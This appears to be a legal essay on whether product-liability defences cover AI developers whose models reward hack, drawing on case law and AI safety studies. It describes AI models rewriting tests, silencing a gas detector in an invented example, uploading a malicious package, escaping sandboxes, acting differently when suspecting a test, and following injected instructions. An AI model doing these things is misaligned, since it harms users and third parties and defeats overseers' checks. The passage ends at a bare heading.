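# State-of-the-art and development-risk defences for unsolved AI alignment problems

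## What the defence claims and what the law asks

Manufacturers raise the state-of-the-art defence in product liability cases, where injured people seek compensation from whoever made or sold the product that hurt them. The manufacturer argues that its product was as safe as knowledge at the time allowed, or that no more could then have been known about its risks. European law has a related rule, the development-risks defence, for defects that nobody could have discovered. Both defences matter to AI developers, who know that their models sometimes cheat on tasks but cannot yet fully prevent it.

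In an invented example, a company sells an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, to manage people's homes. The company's published tests show that the agent games checks in 3% of tasks, getting the task marked as done without doing it. No known training method removes this tendency. A boiler leaks carbon monoxide, the detector sounds, and the resident tells the agent to clear the warning. The agent could shut off the boiler, but it silences the detector instead, and the gas poisons the resident. When the resident sues, the company answers that nobody in the world knows how to build an agent without this flaw.

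The agent's behaviour is a case of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the measure its developers use to train or test it without doing what they meant the measure to capture. Developers train such models partly by trial and error. The model attempts a task, an automatic check scores the attempt, and training makes whatever earned a high score more likely. For example, a programming task may count as finished when a set of tests passes, and a model can get there by repairing the program or by rewriting the tests. If the check does not distinguish between them, training strengthens both. The trained model then has a propensity, a tendency to behave in a certain way in some share of cases even when no one asks for it. Developers can measure how often this happens, and the rates vary with the model and the test, but they cannot predict which task will go wrong.

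### Negligence, strict liability and defect

The resident has two main routes to compensation. Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care, so the court examines what the company knew and what a careful company would have done with that knowledge. Strict liability is liability for harm caused by a defective product, without proof that the maker was careless. The standard American wording is section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a codification of case law that the American Law Institute endorsed in 1965 and most states have adopted. As reproduced in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an open casebook, the section makes someone who sells a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user liable even if the seller "has exercised all possible care". That wording appears to defeat the company's answer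 that it did everything anyone knows how to do, since this amounts to saying that it exercised "all possible care".

The argument survives because the claimant must still prove a defect, and it is hard to define a defect without asking what was possible. Spradley (1983), in *Defensive Use of State of the Art Evidence in Strict Products Liability*, described the resulting confusion. In theory the maker's conduct is irrelevant, yet a court that asks whether a safer design was feasible soon asks what was reasonable, which is a negligence question. The treatment of state-of-the-art evidence also depends largely on why a court thinks strict liability exists. If the purpose is to spread the cost of accidents through prices and insurance, the evidence defeats it, because the victim is left with the loss. If the purpose is to prevent accidents, Spradley thought some of the evidence should count in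 some cases. The threat of damages presumably cannot produce a precaution that no one is able to take.

That last step is open to doubt. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, argues that liability is useful precisely when risks are poorly understood, because lawsuits bring out information and give firms a reason to look for ways to reduce those risks. On this view, excusing a company from liability because no fix exists weakens its incentive to find one.

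The Institute's later restatement, from 1998, divides defects into three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a cracked bolt in one truck. A design defect is a danger present in every unit because of the product's design. To prove one under this restatement, the claimant must point to a reasonable alternative design, which is a feasible and safer version that would have reduced the foreseeable risk. A warning defect exists where reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced the foreseeable risk.

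Reward hacking is hard to classify under this scheme. Every copy of the home agent has the same propensity, which suggests a design defect. But nobody at the company wanted an agent that silences gas detectors, and a claimant could argue that such an agent departs from its intended design just as the cracked bolt does. The label affects what the claimant must prove. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), a pickup truck case reprinted by CALI, the Texas Supreme Court held that a manufacturing defect requires a deviation from the maker's specifications or planned output, while a design claim in Texas requires proof of a safer alternative. A claimant who established a manufacturing defect would therefore not have to answer the argument that no safer design exists. Design defect is still the more natural label, because the company shipped exactly the model it had built and tested.

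Courts have two tests for a design defect. A product fails the consumer-expectations test if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. It fails the risk-benefit test, often called risk-utility, if the benefits of its design do not outweigh the dangers. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that failing either test is enough. Other states have moved towards the risk-benefit test, and about half have dropped or restricted the consumer-expectations test, according to Clune (2024) in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*.

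The choice of test could decide the carbon-monoxide case. Hardly anyone who asks for a gas warning to be cleared expects the detector to be silenced and the boiler left running, and the state of research on reward hacking does not affect that expectation. The company might reply that its published 3% figure told consumers what to expect, but that reply is weak in California. In *Barker*, the California Supreme Court noted that it had earlier refused to let a product's poor reputation reduce the maker's responsibility, and had allowed a claim over a power mower with an unguarded hole that any buyer could see.

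The company does better under the risk-benefit test. It can weigh the agent's usefulness in many homes against rare failures, and it can challenge the resident to name a safer design. The outcome then depends on how broadly the court defines "the design". If the alternative has to be a model without the propensity, none exists. If it can be the same model in a house where a simple circuit cuts off the boiler whenever the detector trips, and the agent cannot control the detector, ordinary engineering can provide it.

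All of this assumes that the agent is a product, which American courts have not settled. They long treated software as a service and left disputes over it mostly to contract law, according to McWaters and Stubblefield's *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (2026). In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which a mother brought after her son's death, a federal court in Florida held that a companion chatbot was a product so far as her claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a California court rejected the product claims because it regarded social media platforms as services, though a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. OpenAI, which faces twelve coordinated lawsuits in California, calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings,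 as the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports.

Even if courts rule that AI systems are products, they might not impose strict liability. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely to do so under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. In the European Union, a directive that applies from 9 December 2026 explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product.

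### Three claims under one phrase

Spradley counted at least six meanings of "state of the art" in court opinions and legal writing. Three matter most for AI. A company that uses the phrase loosely can seem to claim all three when it has evidence for only one.

One claim is that nobody could have known of the risk. Spradley's example is DES, a drug that millions of women took to prevent miscarriage before researchers linked it to cancer in their daughters. The home-agent company cannot claim this, because it published the failure rate itself, but it could not know which task would fail. Spradley put that situation in a separate class, where the maker knows of the hazard in general but cannot detect it in a particular item. Blood suppliers, for example, once knew that some donations carried hepatitis but could not tell which. A maker can still warn about a statistical risk of this sort and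 plan for it.

A maker may also argue that nobody could have removed the risk. This is true of the home agent, and it is the most serious form of the defence. But courts usually ask whether the risk could have been reduced, not only whether it could have been removed. The 1998 restatement refers to risks that an alternative design could have "reduced or avoided", so proof that no one can bring 3% down to zero does not show that no one could have brought it down to 1%, or made the same failures less dangerous. Some courts assess what was possible when the maker built the product, while *Barker*, as Spradley reads it, allows a jury to judge the design with hindsight at trial. If researchers found a remedy for reward hacking between the poisoning and the verdict, the choice between these approaches could decide the case.

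The remaining claim is that everybody in the industry does the same, which defendants often present as if it were evidence of technical limits. In *Barker* the loader company's experts testified that no competing loader of similar lifting height came with stabilising arms, and that no transmission made for such vehicles had a "park" position. This is evidence of what manufacturers chose to sell. In *Lenhardt v. Ford Motor Company* (1984), a case about transmissions that slipped from park into reverse, the Washington Supreme Court explicitly distinguished custom from state-of-the-art evidence, which concerns whether safer designs were technologically feasible. Boyd and Ingberman (1995), in *Should ‘State of the Art’ Safety Be a Defense Against Liability?*, found that the defence's effect on product safety depends on whether courts test for technological advancement or for customary practice.

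The best-known answer to the custom claim is *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a Second Circuit opinion by Judge Learned Hand. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges north from Virginia when a gale off New Jersey sank two of the barges. Masters of other tows who had received weather reports had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. The two tugs missed the evening forecast of stronger winds because the only radios aboard belonged to the crews and did not work. The tugs' owner had not supplied radios, and only one line in the trade did.

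Hand held the tugs liable all the same. He wrote that common practice is usually a fair guide to reasonable care, but that an entire trade may lag in adopting new devices, and courts ultimately decide what care is required. He added, in a passage preserved in Whitney's teaching edition of *The T.J. Hooper*, that some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Hand did not need to go that far, because there was no settled custom about radios. Some owners had thought them necessary, and Hand said only that those owners were right and the others too slack.

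For an AI developer, this means that rivals shipping agents with the same propensity, and the same control over household alarms, is only some evidence of reasonable care. A single competitor that keeps its agent away from gas detectors could rebut that evidence. Hand was writing about a device that was cheap, fairly reliable and on the market, so *The T. J. Hooper* does not help a claimant who complains that the developer failed to use a training method no one has invented. But the tug owner was liable even though no one could have stopped the storm, because a radio would have kept the barges away from it.

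### What a developer can do about a risk it cannot remove

If nobody knows how to fix the propensity, that explains why it was still in the model, but not why the company gave the model control of a gas detector. A developer that cannot remove a propensity can still release the model as it is, release it with a warning, restrict what it can do, or withhold it.

Releasing the agent unchanged is the choice most exposed to a negligence claim. In *Garcia*, the court took the mother's allegations as true because it was deciding whether the claims could proceed. It held that companies that knew of a product's risks and released it anyway had created a foreseeable risk within their control. They therefore owed a duty, in the words McWaters and Stubblefield quote, "either to lessen the risk or see that sufficient precautions" were taken. A developer can owe that duty even if it cannot eliminate the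 risk.

A warning would tell buyers that the agent falsely reports completing about 3 tasks in 100 and that they should not rely on it for alarms. American law gives great weight to warnings for products that no one can make safe, under comment k to section 402A. The practical value of a warning is less certain here, because buyers who know the rate still cannot tell which reports are false, and a guest asleep in the next room will not have seen the warning.

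Restriction limits the damage the propensity can do but does not change the propensity itself. The company could cut the agent off from detectors, boilers and locks, or require a person to confirm any action that affects them. The agent would be less useful, and some risk would remain, because a model that games checks may do so in a task nobody thought to restrict.

Withholding the model prevents the harm but gives up all the benefit, and it can leave a record that a claimant later uses to argue that the company knew of a defect. The claimant in *Garcia* alleged that Google decided in 2021 not to launch the model that later became Character.AI, after employees worried that users would read too much meaning into its text. According to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, the court thought this could support an inference that Google actually knew Character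 Technologies was distributing a defective product. At that stage the court could not consider any evidence from Google about efforts to correct the problem after 2021.

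## Reward hacking: what developers know and what they cannot yet remove

The state-of-the-art defence rests on the factual claim that developers cannot stop their models from reward hacking. Research supports this if "stop" means eliminate. It gives much less support to a developer's claim that they could have done nothing, because researchers have repeatedly cut the rate of reward hacking by changing training, instructions or permissions.

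### How an imperfect score produces cheating

Training these models by trial and error is called reinforcement learning. The proxy reward is the score from the automatic check, and the true reward is what the developer wants, such as a properly repaired program.

Suppose a model honestly tries to repair a program 98% of the time and rewrites the tests 2% of the time. Honest attempts pass half the time, and rewritten tests always pass. In a simplified form of training, each strategy becomes more common in proportion to its average score. Rewriting scores twice as high as repairing on average, so the ratio of rewriting to repairing doubles every round. The model rewrites the tests in about 4% of attempts after one round, 40% after five and 95% after ten. Over those ten rounds the average score climbs from 51% to 98%, so a developer who watched only the score would think the training had gone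 well, even though the share of programs the model really repairs has fallen from 49% to 2%.

If the developer adds a check that catches 60% of rewritten tests and scores them zero, rewriting scores 0.4 on average, against 0.5 for honest work, and falls to about 0.2% of attempts after ten rounds. On harder programs, which the model can honestly repair only one time in ten, rewriting still scores four times as high as honest work and makes up most attempts within five rounds. An imperfect check can therefore remove most of the cheating on one kind of task and hardly any on another.

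A model can reward hack even when it understands the request. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, describes models that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code to get impossibly high scores. When METR asked the same models about such strategies, the models disavowed them and showed awareness that users did not want them. Developers therefore cannot assume that a model that describes the rules correctly will follow them.

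### What the mathematics proves

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising a proxy could make behaviour worse. They call a way of behaving a policy, which fixes how likely the system is to take each action in each situation. Let J_proxy(π) be the average score that policy π earns on the proxy, and J_true(π) what it earns on the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

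J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the score and makes the outcome worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot earns points only for the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. If it earns points for both the attic and the bedroom, and its choices involve no chance, a higher score never leaves the owner worse off. But if the robot can act randomly, a higher score can again mean a worse result. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic nine times in ten scores only 0.9 on average but is worth 1.9.

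Skalse and colleagues proved that the problem is general. When all stochastic policies (those that choose actions by chance) are allowed, a proxy is safe from hacking only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so scores every policy the same. This is because a policy's average score is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of those frequencies. If the two directions differ and the policy can change freely, some small change raises its score on one reward and lowers its score on the other.

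This theorem establishes that a harmful switch exists somewhere among all possible policies, but it gives no estimate of how likely training is to make that switch. It therefore doesn't prove that no safer product can exist, though a developer might cite it for that. The definition also takes no account of severity, so a reversal counts whether it kills someone or leaves an attic slightly dusty. Skalse and colleagues acknowledged that their definition is conservative, and left open whether a hackable proxy might be safe in a probabilistic or approximate sense. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a good definition needs a threshold, so that reward hacking occurs only when the true reward falls below it. A definition with a threshold is closer to the test in a product case, where the claimant has to show an unreasonable danger and not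 just some imperfection.

The theorem also depends on which policies the system can choose from. Skalse and colleagues found that useful unhackable proxies always exist when the set of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this result in corrected form, adding the condition that the policies' action frequencies do not all lie on one line. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) guarantees that its repaired reward cannot be hacked when the system chooses between just two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is best under the repaired reward. *Imperfect World Models* also extends the impossibility result to the exploitation of flawed world models, but finds no matching guarantee for finite sets in that setting.

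### What changes the rate

How often a model cheats depends heavily on conditions that a developer controls. The clearest evidence comes from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which took programming tasks from two established benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. One version changed a single expected answer, and the other added a test that conflicted with an existing one. The researchers told the models to follow the written instructions and not to modify the tests. No honest solution could pass, so the researchers could count every pass as cheating without having to judge whether an odd-looking solution was dishonest.

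OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks that had been made impossible by altering one answer. SWE-bench consists of real software repairs that often span several files. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the equivalent tasks from LiveCodeBench, which are short and self-contained. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models in the study cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Models cheated more often on the impossible versions of originally easy tasks than on those of harder ones, perhaps because a convincing cheat also takes some understanding of the program.

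Zhong and colleagues then tried several precautions, none of which required retraining the model:

| Precaution | Effect on cheating | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions to stop and report a flawed test | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% on short tasks with conflicting tests | OpenAI's o3 still cheated on 33%, and on the SWE-bench tasks GPT-5 fell only from 66% to 54% |
| Hiding the tests | Close to zero | Models did worse on ordinary tasks |
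| Making the tests read-only | Prevented edits to the tests | Other forms of cheating continued |
| Letting the model stop and ask for a human | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, and o3 from 49% to 12% | Much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |

These are alternative designs in the ordinary sense, and some are cheap. A claimant could use the results to answer a developer who says that only a breakthrough in training would have helped. But a remedy that works for one product may not work for another, since the option to stop greatly changed GPT-5's behaviour but had much less effect on Opus 4.1. A developer also cannot rely on a second model to catch the remaining cheating, because AI monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on the short tasks but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks, which are closer to commercial work.

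Such precautions leave the trained tendency to cheat in place. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined this tendency in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat, through documents or prompts, and trained it on programming exercises that Anthropic used for its real products. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to passing tests. For example, it cooperated with malicious users, and in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code meant for safety research.

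Three remedies worked against this spread: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in that setting. With inoculation prompting, the model still learns to cheat, but it no longer generalises from cheating to wider misconduct. Standard safety training on chat-style conversations was less effective. The model then behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when working as an agent, so a developer who tested only conversation would have believed the problem solved.

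A team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, later reported some of the same spread outside a commercial developer's training exercises (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). According to a paper on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, an effective inoculation prompt can be hard to pick in advance, and longer training sometimes weakened the effect. Even so, a developer that trained a model in 2026 could choose from published remedies, and a claimant can ask which of them it tried.

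### Successive models in 2026

Developers publish measured rates of reward hacking in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's cards are useful here because the company has released several versions of its most capable model, Claude Mythos, within months. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company sells the same underlying model to the general public as Claude Fable, with stronger safeguards against misuse.

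The April 2026 card for an early version, Mythos Preview, included tests on impossible tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a set of published notes on that card, reports how often the model cheated with and without an instruction not to.

A second comparison was based on a real incident. During a cybersecurity exercise, the prompt stated that Mythos 5 had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described recreating the situation in a simulation and testing newer models in it.

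In the third comparison, from November 2026, Anthropic tested whether models would use credentials or files from outside a sandbox, a closed environment that it had weakened for the test. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported an improvement, and *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) gave the figures.

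| Test | Earlier model | Later model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming tasks | Opus 4.6: 45.0% | Mythos Preview: 37.5% | *Reward Hacking* |
| The same, with an instruction not to cheat | Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Mythos Preview: 20.0% | *Reward Hacking* |
| Impossible tasks on a computer screen | Opus 4.6: 24.0% | Mythos Preview: 13.3% | *Reward Hacking* |
| The same, with an instruction not to cheat | Opus 4.6: 31.6% | Mythos Preview: 3.8% | *Reward Hacking* |
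| Severely harmful action in the simulated incident | Mythos 5: about 80% | Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5: about 30% | Anthropic |
| Using credentials or files from outside the sandbox | Mythos 5: 39% | Mythos 5.2: 3.1% | Help Net Security |

Rates can be compared only within a row, because the tests differ from row to row. The first four rows measure reward hacking in the narrow sense. The last two measure a related behaviour, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes as a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The testers built situations that invite the behaviour, so none of these figures is a failure rate in ordinary use. Telling a model not to cheat does not reliably stop it from cheating. On the computer-screen tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated more often with that instruction than without it.

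The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately enabled and the usual safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Concern about Mythos 5 therefore rests on more than Anthropic's own simulations.

The rate fell more than twelvefold, from 39% to 3.1%, and Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, scored 3.3% on the same test. After such results, a developer cannot credibly claim that nothing reduces this behaviour, but it can still argue that nobody knew how to reduce it when the earlier model was released. That defence would carry weight in states that judge a design by what was known at the time.

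How the improvement came about weakens that answer somewhat. Anthropic could not find a single cause for what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task. But it suspects that newer models do this less because of updated training exercises, and it found that adding more alignment exercises reduced the behaviour on a test kept out of training. It seems a developer could have added more exercises of a familiar kind earlier. The developer might reply that it needed the incidents to learn which exercises were missing.

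Newer or more capable models are not always more dangerous, despite what *ImpossibleBench* found in 2025. In its June 2026 system card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic rates the model above Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, but below more capable models in the Opus and Mythos classes. Someone injured by Sonnet 5 could therefore point to a safer Anthropic model as an alternative design, though Anthropic might answer that a different class of model is a different product.

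### When the model suspects a test

All these comparisons assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use, which has become harder to defend. During audits, Anthropic's investigators examine a model's internal activity and score, from 1 to 10, how far it treats the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means that this suspicion is connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique on LessWrong, reports these figures and criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of whether the suspicion made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

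Using a looser measure, the UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility of an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that considers this possibility may not act on it, but if it does, the frequency matters a great deal. In a hypothetical test, a model misbehaves in 3% of all runs, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 43% of runs, it misbehaves in about 5% of the others. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, it misbehaves in 75% of the others. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this, but the published rate alone does not rule it out.

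Suspicion can also raise the measured rate. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which it was. Some of them might have held back on a real network. This is little reassurance, because Mythos 5 took its harmful actions on the real internet while repeatedly describing its surroundings as a simulation.

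Training can distort the measurements too. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that it had trained a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of its evaluations. Misbehaviour on that evaluation fell, but results on separate audits did not improve. The company called such methods risky because they "reduce our ability to detect misalignment". A court told that a model's rate of misbehaviour has fallen should therefore ask whether the developer trained it on material similar to the test.

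Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, according to Help Net Security. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed, but described such assessments as "ultimately" a matter of "vibes". This uncertainty would hurt both sides in litigation, because a developer could not treat 3.1% as proof of safety and a claimant could not treat the fall from 39% as proof that a dependable remedy existed.

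### What developers concede

Developers have said openly that some of these problems may last. The plainest statement concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email so that an agent reading it obeys the attacker and not the user. Unlike reward hacking, prompt injection needs an attacker, but it raises the same legal issue of a known weakness without a complete cure. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about the company's web browser with a built-in agent, says that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams and social engineering. In OpenAI's own demonstration, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply.

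According to the same post, OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses before criminals did, retrained the agent against the attacks it found, and designed the agent to ask for confirmation before sending an email or making a purchase. The company also advised users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible and to give it narrow instructions. Either party could cite the post in court, because it is evidence both that no complete solution existed and that OpenAI knew of the danger and had several ways to reduce it.

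Critics disputed the comparison with scams. The technology site The Decoder argued that it shifts responsibility onto users, because people can learn to resist social engineering but only OpenAI can repair its agent. It also argued that using agents for banking or confidential documents is hard to justify while the flaw remains unsolved. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported that experts see such risks as "a feature not a bug". If they are right, the danger is inherent in the agent's ability to read and act on anything it finds, and developers can reduce it mainly by limiting that ability.

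Anthropic has similarly admitted that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning "becomes harder as models advance", and called the wider problem "unsettled science".

### Known, reducible and left over

Anthropic said that the behaviour in its 2026 incidents was more severe than anything it had reported before, but that it had described milder forms in earlier system cards. Its pre-release audits did not reveal that severity. A developer in this position can say it did not foresee how severe the behaviour would be, but not that it was unaware of the tendency. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has separate sections for known and unknown misalignment, and argues, in part, that expected harm from the known kind is low.

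Developers can reduce how often the behaviour occurs and how much damage it does. When Anthropic tested its newer safeguards on the incidents, live monitors that block actions reliably caught the behaviour, and the cybersecurity filters on Fable 5 would have stopped all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. A monitor that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case. Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, a measure that requires no progress in alignment research.

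No one can yet bring the rate of reward hacking to zero, or show by testing that it is zero. In a September 2026 document on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, all of them aimed at finishing the user's task. That could still mean nearly 100 cases per million completions. The August risk report also lists as a limitation that models' propensities could change suddenly as they grow. A developer can truthfully call this remaining risk unsolved, provided it took the available precautions.

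## Vaccines: the American rule for unavoidably unsafe products

In American law, comment k, a note to section 402A, protects a company that sells a product it knows is dangerous, provided that nobody can make the product safe, it is useful enough and it carries a proper warning. The leading cases concern drugs and vaccines, so an AI developer who relied on them would have to show that its model resembles a vaccine in the ways that mattered to the courts.

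### What comment k requires

The debate over section 402A centred on manufacturing defects. Drugs were a difficult case because they harm some patients even when manufactured correctly. At the American Law Institute's 1961 meeting, one member warned that strict liability for drugs had a "very serious tendency to stifle medical research and testing". According to *Brown v. Superior Court* (Mosk, 1988), a unanimous California Supreme Court opinion, the members still voted against exempting prescription drugs, and then against stating such an exemption in a comment. William Prosser, the law professor who drafted the section, wrote comment k anyway, and the Institute published it in 1965. *Drug Design Liability* (Henderson and Twerski, 2015) describes the comment as a strategic move to protect section 402A from attack, and as "an ill-conceived jumble of ideas".

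Prosser's main example was the Pasteur rabies vaccine. It often did serious damage, but the disease always led to "a dreadful death", so doctors were fully justified in using it. *Comment k*, reproduced by the Climate Change and Public Health Law Site (2002), sets four conditions: nobody can make the product safe for its intended and ordinary use "in the present state of human knowledge", the maker has prepared it properly, it comes with proper directions and warnings, and its usefulness justifies selling it despite the risk.

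A product that meets these conditions is not defective, so a strict liability claim over its design fails. But the maker remains strictly liable for manufacturing defects and can still be liable for negligent design, as Sabraw (1985) explained in *Kearl v. Lederle Laboratories*. In the trial that led to the Idaho Supreme Court's *Toner v. Lederle Laboratories* (1987), a jury rejected strict liability for a vaccine that had caused paralysis but found its maker negligent. The home-agent company could likewise avoid strict liability under comment k but be found negligent for giving the agent control of a gas detector.

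Henderson and Twerski complain that the comment confuses two issues. Its heading, "Unavoidably unsafe products", suggests dangers that belong to a whole category of product. A car, for example, would be much safer without an engine, but it would be useless. The comment's opening words refer to the limits of human knowledge, which to a modern lawyer suggests risks that nobody could have discovered. Developers know about reward hacking but don't know how to cure it, so it fits neither description. The comment's literal wording still covers it, and the rabies vaccine was in much the same position.

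The comment also covers new or experimental drugs for which there has been too little time to establish safety. This passage gives only weak support to a developer that releases new models every few months. Henderson and Twerski say it has never played a mainstream role in product liability, and they note that federal law requires the patient's informed consent for tests of experimental drugs. Wisconsin's highest court, in a case Mosk cites, applied comment k only to drugs that makers had released without adequate testing because of urgent circumstances, and pressure from competitors is hardly urgent in that sense.

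### All drugs, or one product at a time

Courts split over whether comment k protects every prescription drug or only those whose makers can show that the danger was unavoidable. *Kearl* is the leading case for the narrower view. In 1978 a mother took her four-month-old daughter, Elizabeth, to a county clinic for the oral polio vaccine, which contains weakened live virus. She read in an information sheet that about one vaccination in four million left someone permanently crippled, and signed a consent form. About four weeks later Elizabeth began to develop paralysis. A jury awarded $800,000, but the appeal court reversed the judgment because the trial judge should have decided whether the vaccine was exempt from the ordinary design-defect tests before letting the jury apply them.

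Sabraw said the judge should have asked whether the maker intended the product to provide "an exceptionally important benefit", whether the risk was both substantial and unavoidable when the maker distributed the product, and whether the public's interest in having the product outweighed its interest in holding the maker strictly accountable. On this test, a risk is unavoidable only if the maker had reduced it as far as science then allowed and no alternative product would have served the full purpose equally well. An injected polio vaccine made from killed virus carried no known risk of paralysis, but the evidence suggested that it did not stop people from carrying the disease to others, so a court could find that it was no substitute. Sabraw contrasted this with a contraceptive pill whose maker deserved no exemption because it also sold an equally effective pill with half the oestrogen.

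The New Jersey Supreme Court had taken a similar position in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), about an antibiotic that discoloured a girl's teeth. In a passage that Sabraw quotes, the court saw no reason to give all drug makers "a blanket immunity" and said courts should decide case by case.

*Brown* reached the opposite conclusion. The plaintiffs were women who said that DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage, had injured them before birth. Mosk held that the maker of a prescription drug is not strictly liable for the drug's design if it prepared the drug properly and warned of the dangers it knew of or could reasonably have discovered.

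Mosk's main argument was that fear of large judgments might stop companies from developing new drugs or selling existing ones, and that the cost of insurance might make medicine unaffordable. He cited the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTP). Its price rose from 11 cents a dose in 1982 to $11.40 in 1986, of which $8 went into an insurance reserve. Lawsuits rose from one in 1978 to 219 in 1985. Mosk accepted that companies might make some drugs safer by withholding them until science advanced, but he thought such delays would usually harm the public, because drugs save lives and relieve pain.

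Mosk rejected the *Kearl* test because he thought the test itself would discourage research. A company could not know in advance whether a judge, perhaps many years later, would consider its drug important enough, and two judges might disagree about the same drug. Judges in Ohio disagreed that year about a whooping-cough vaccine. In *White v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc*, Douglas (1988) agreed with his colleagues that courts should decide case by case, but disagreed that the vaccine was unavoidably unsafe. Mosk conceded that it seemed unjust to give the makers of thalidomide the same protection as the makers of penicillin. A lawyer for the plaintiffs called the ruling "anti-consumer" in the Los Angeles Times' *Firms Win Protection Against Lawsuits Over Defective Drugs*.

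The figures are weaker evidence for the innovation argument than they seem. Mosk acknowledged that the price rises happened while almost every state already followed comment k. He inferred that a harsher rule would have made matters worse. That is plausible, but the same facts show that comment k did not keep vaccines cheap or protect their makers from lawsuits.

For an AI developer, the choice between these approaches affects who bears the burden of proof. Henderson and Twerski observe that case-by-case courts ask roughly the same question as in an ordinary design claim, whether a reasonable alternative existed, but require the maker to prove that there was none. That would be hard for a developer if its competitors or its own researchers had published ways to reduce reward hacking. Under *Brown*, drug makers do not bear this burden, but Mosk's reasons were specific to drugs.

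New Jersey has a similar defence for products in general. Under the New Jersey Courts' *Charge 5.40D-4*, a model jury instruction, the maker is not liable if no practical and technically feasible design would have prevented the injury "without substantially impairing" the product's functions. The instruction refers to the plaintiff's injury rather than the underlying flaw, so the home-agent company would have to explain why a boiler cut-off was not feasible.

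### Two meanings of "unavoidable"

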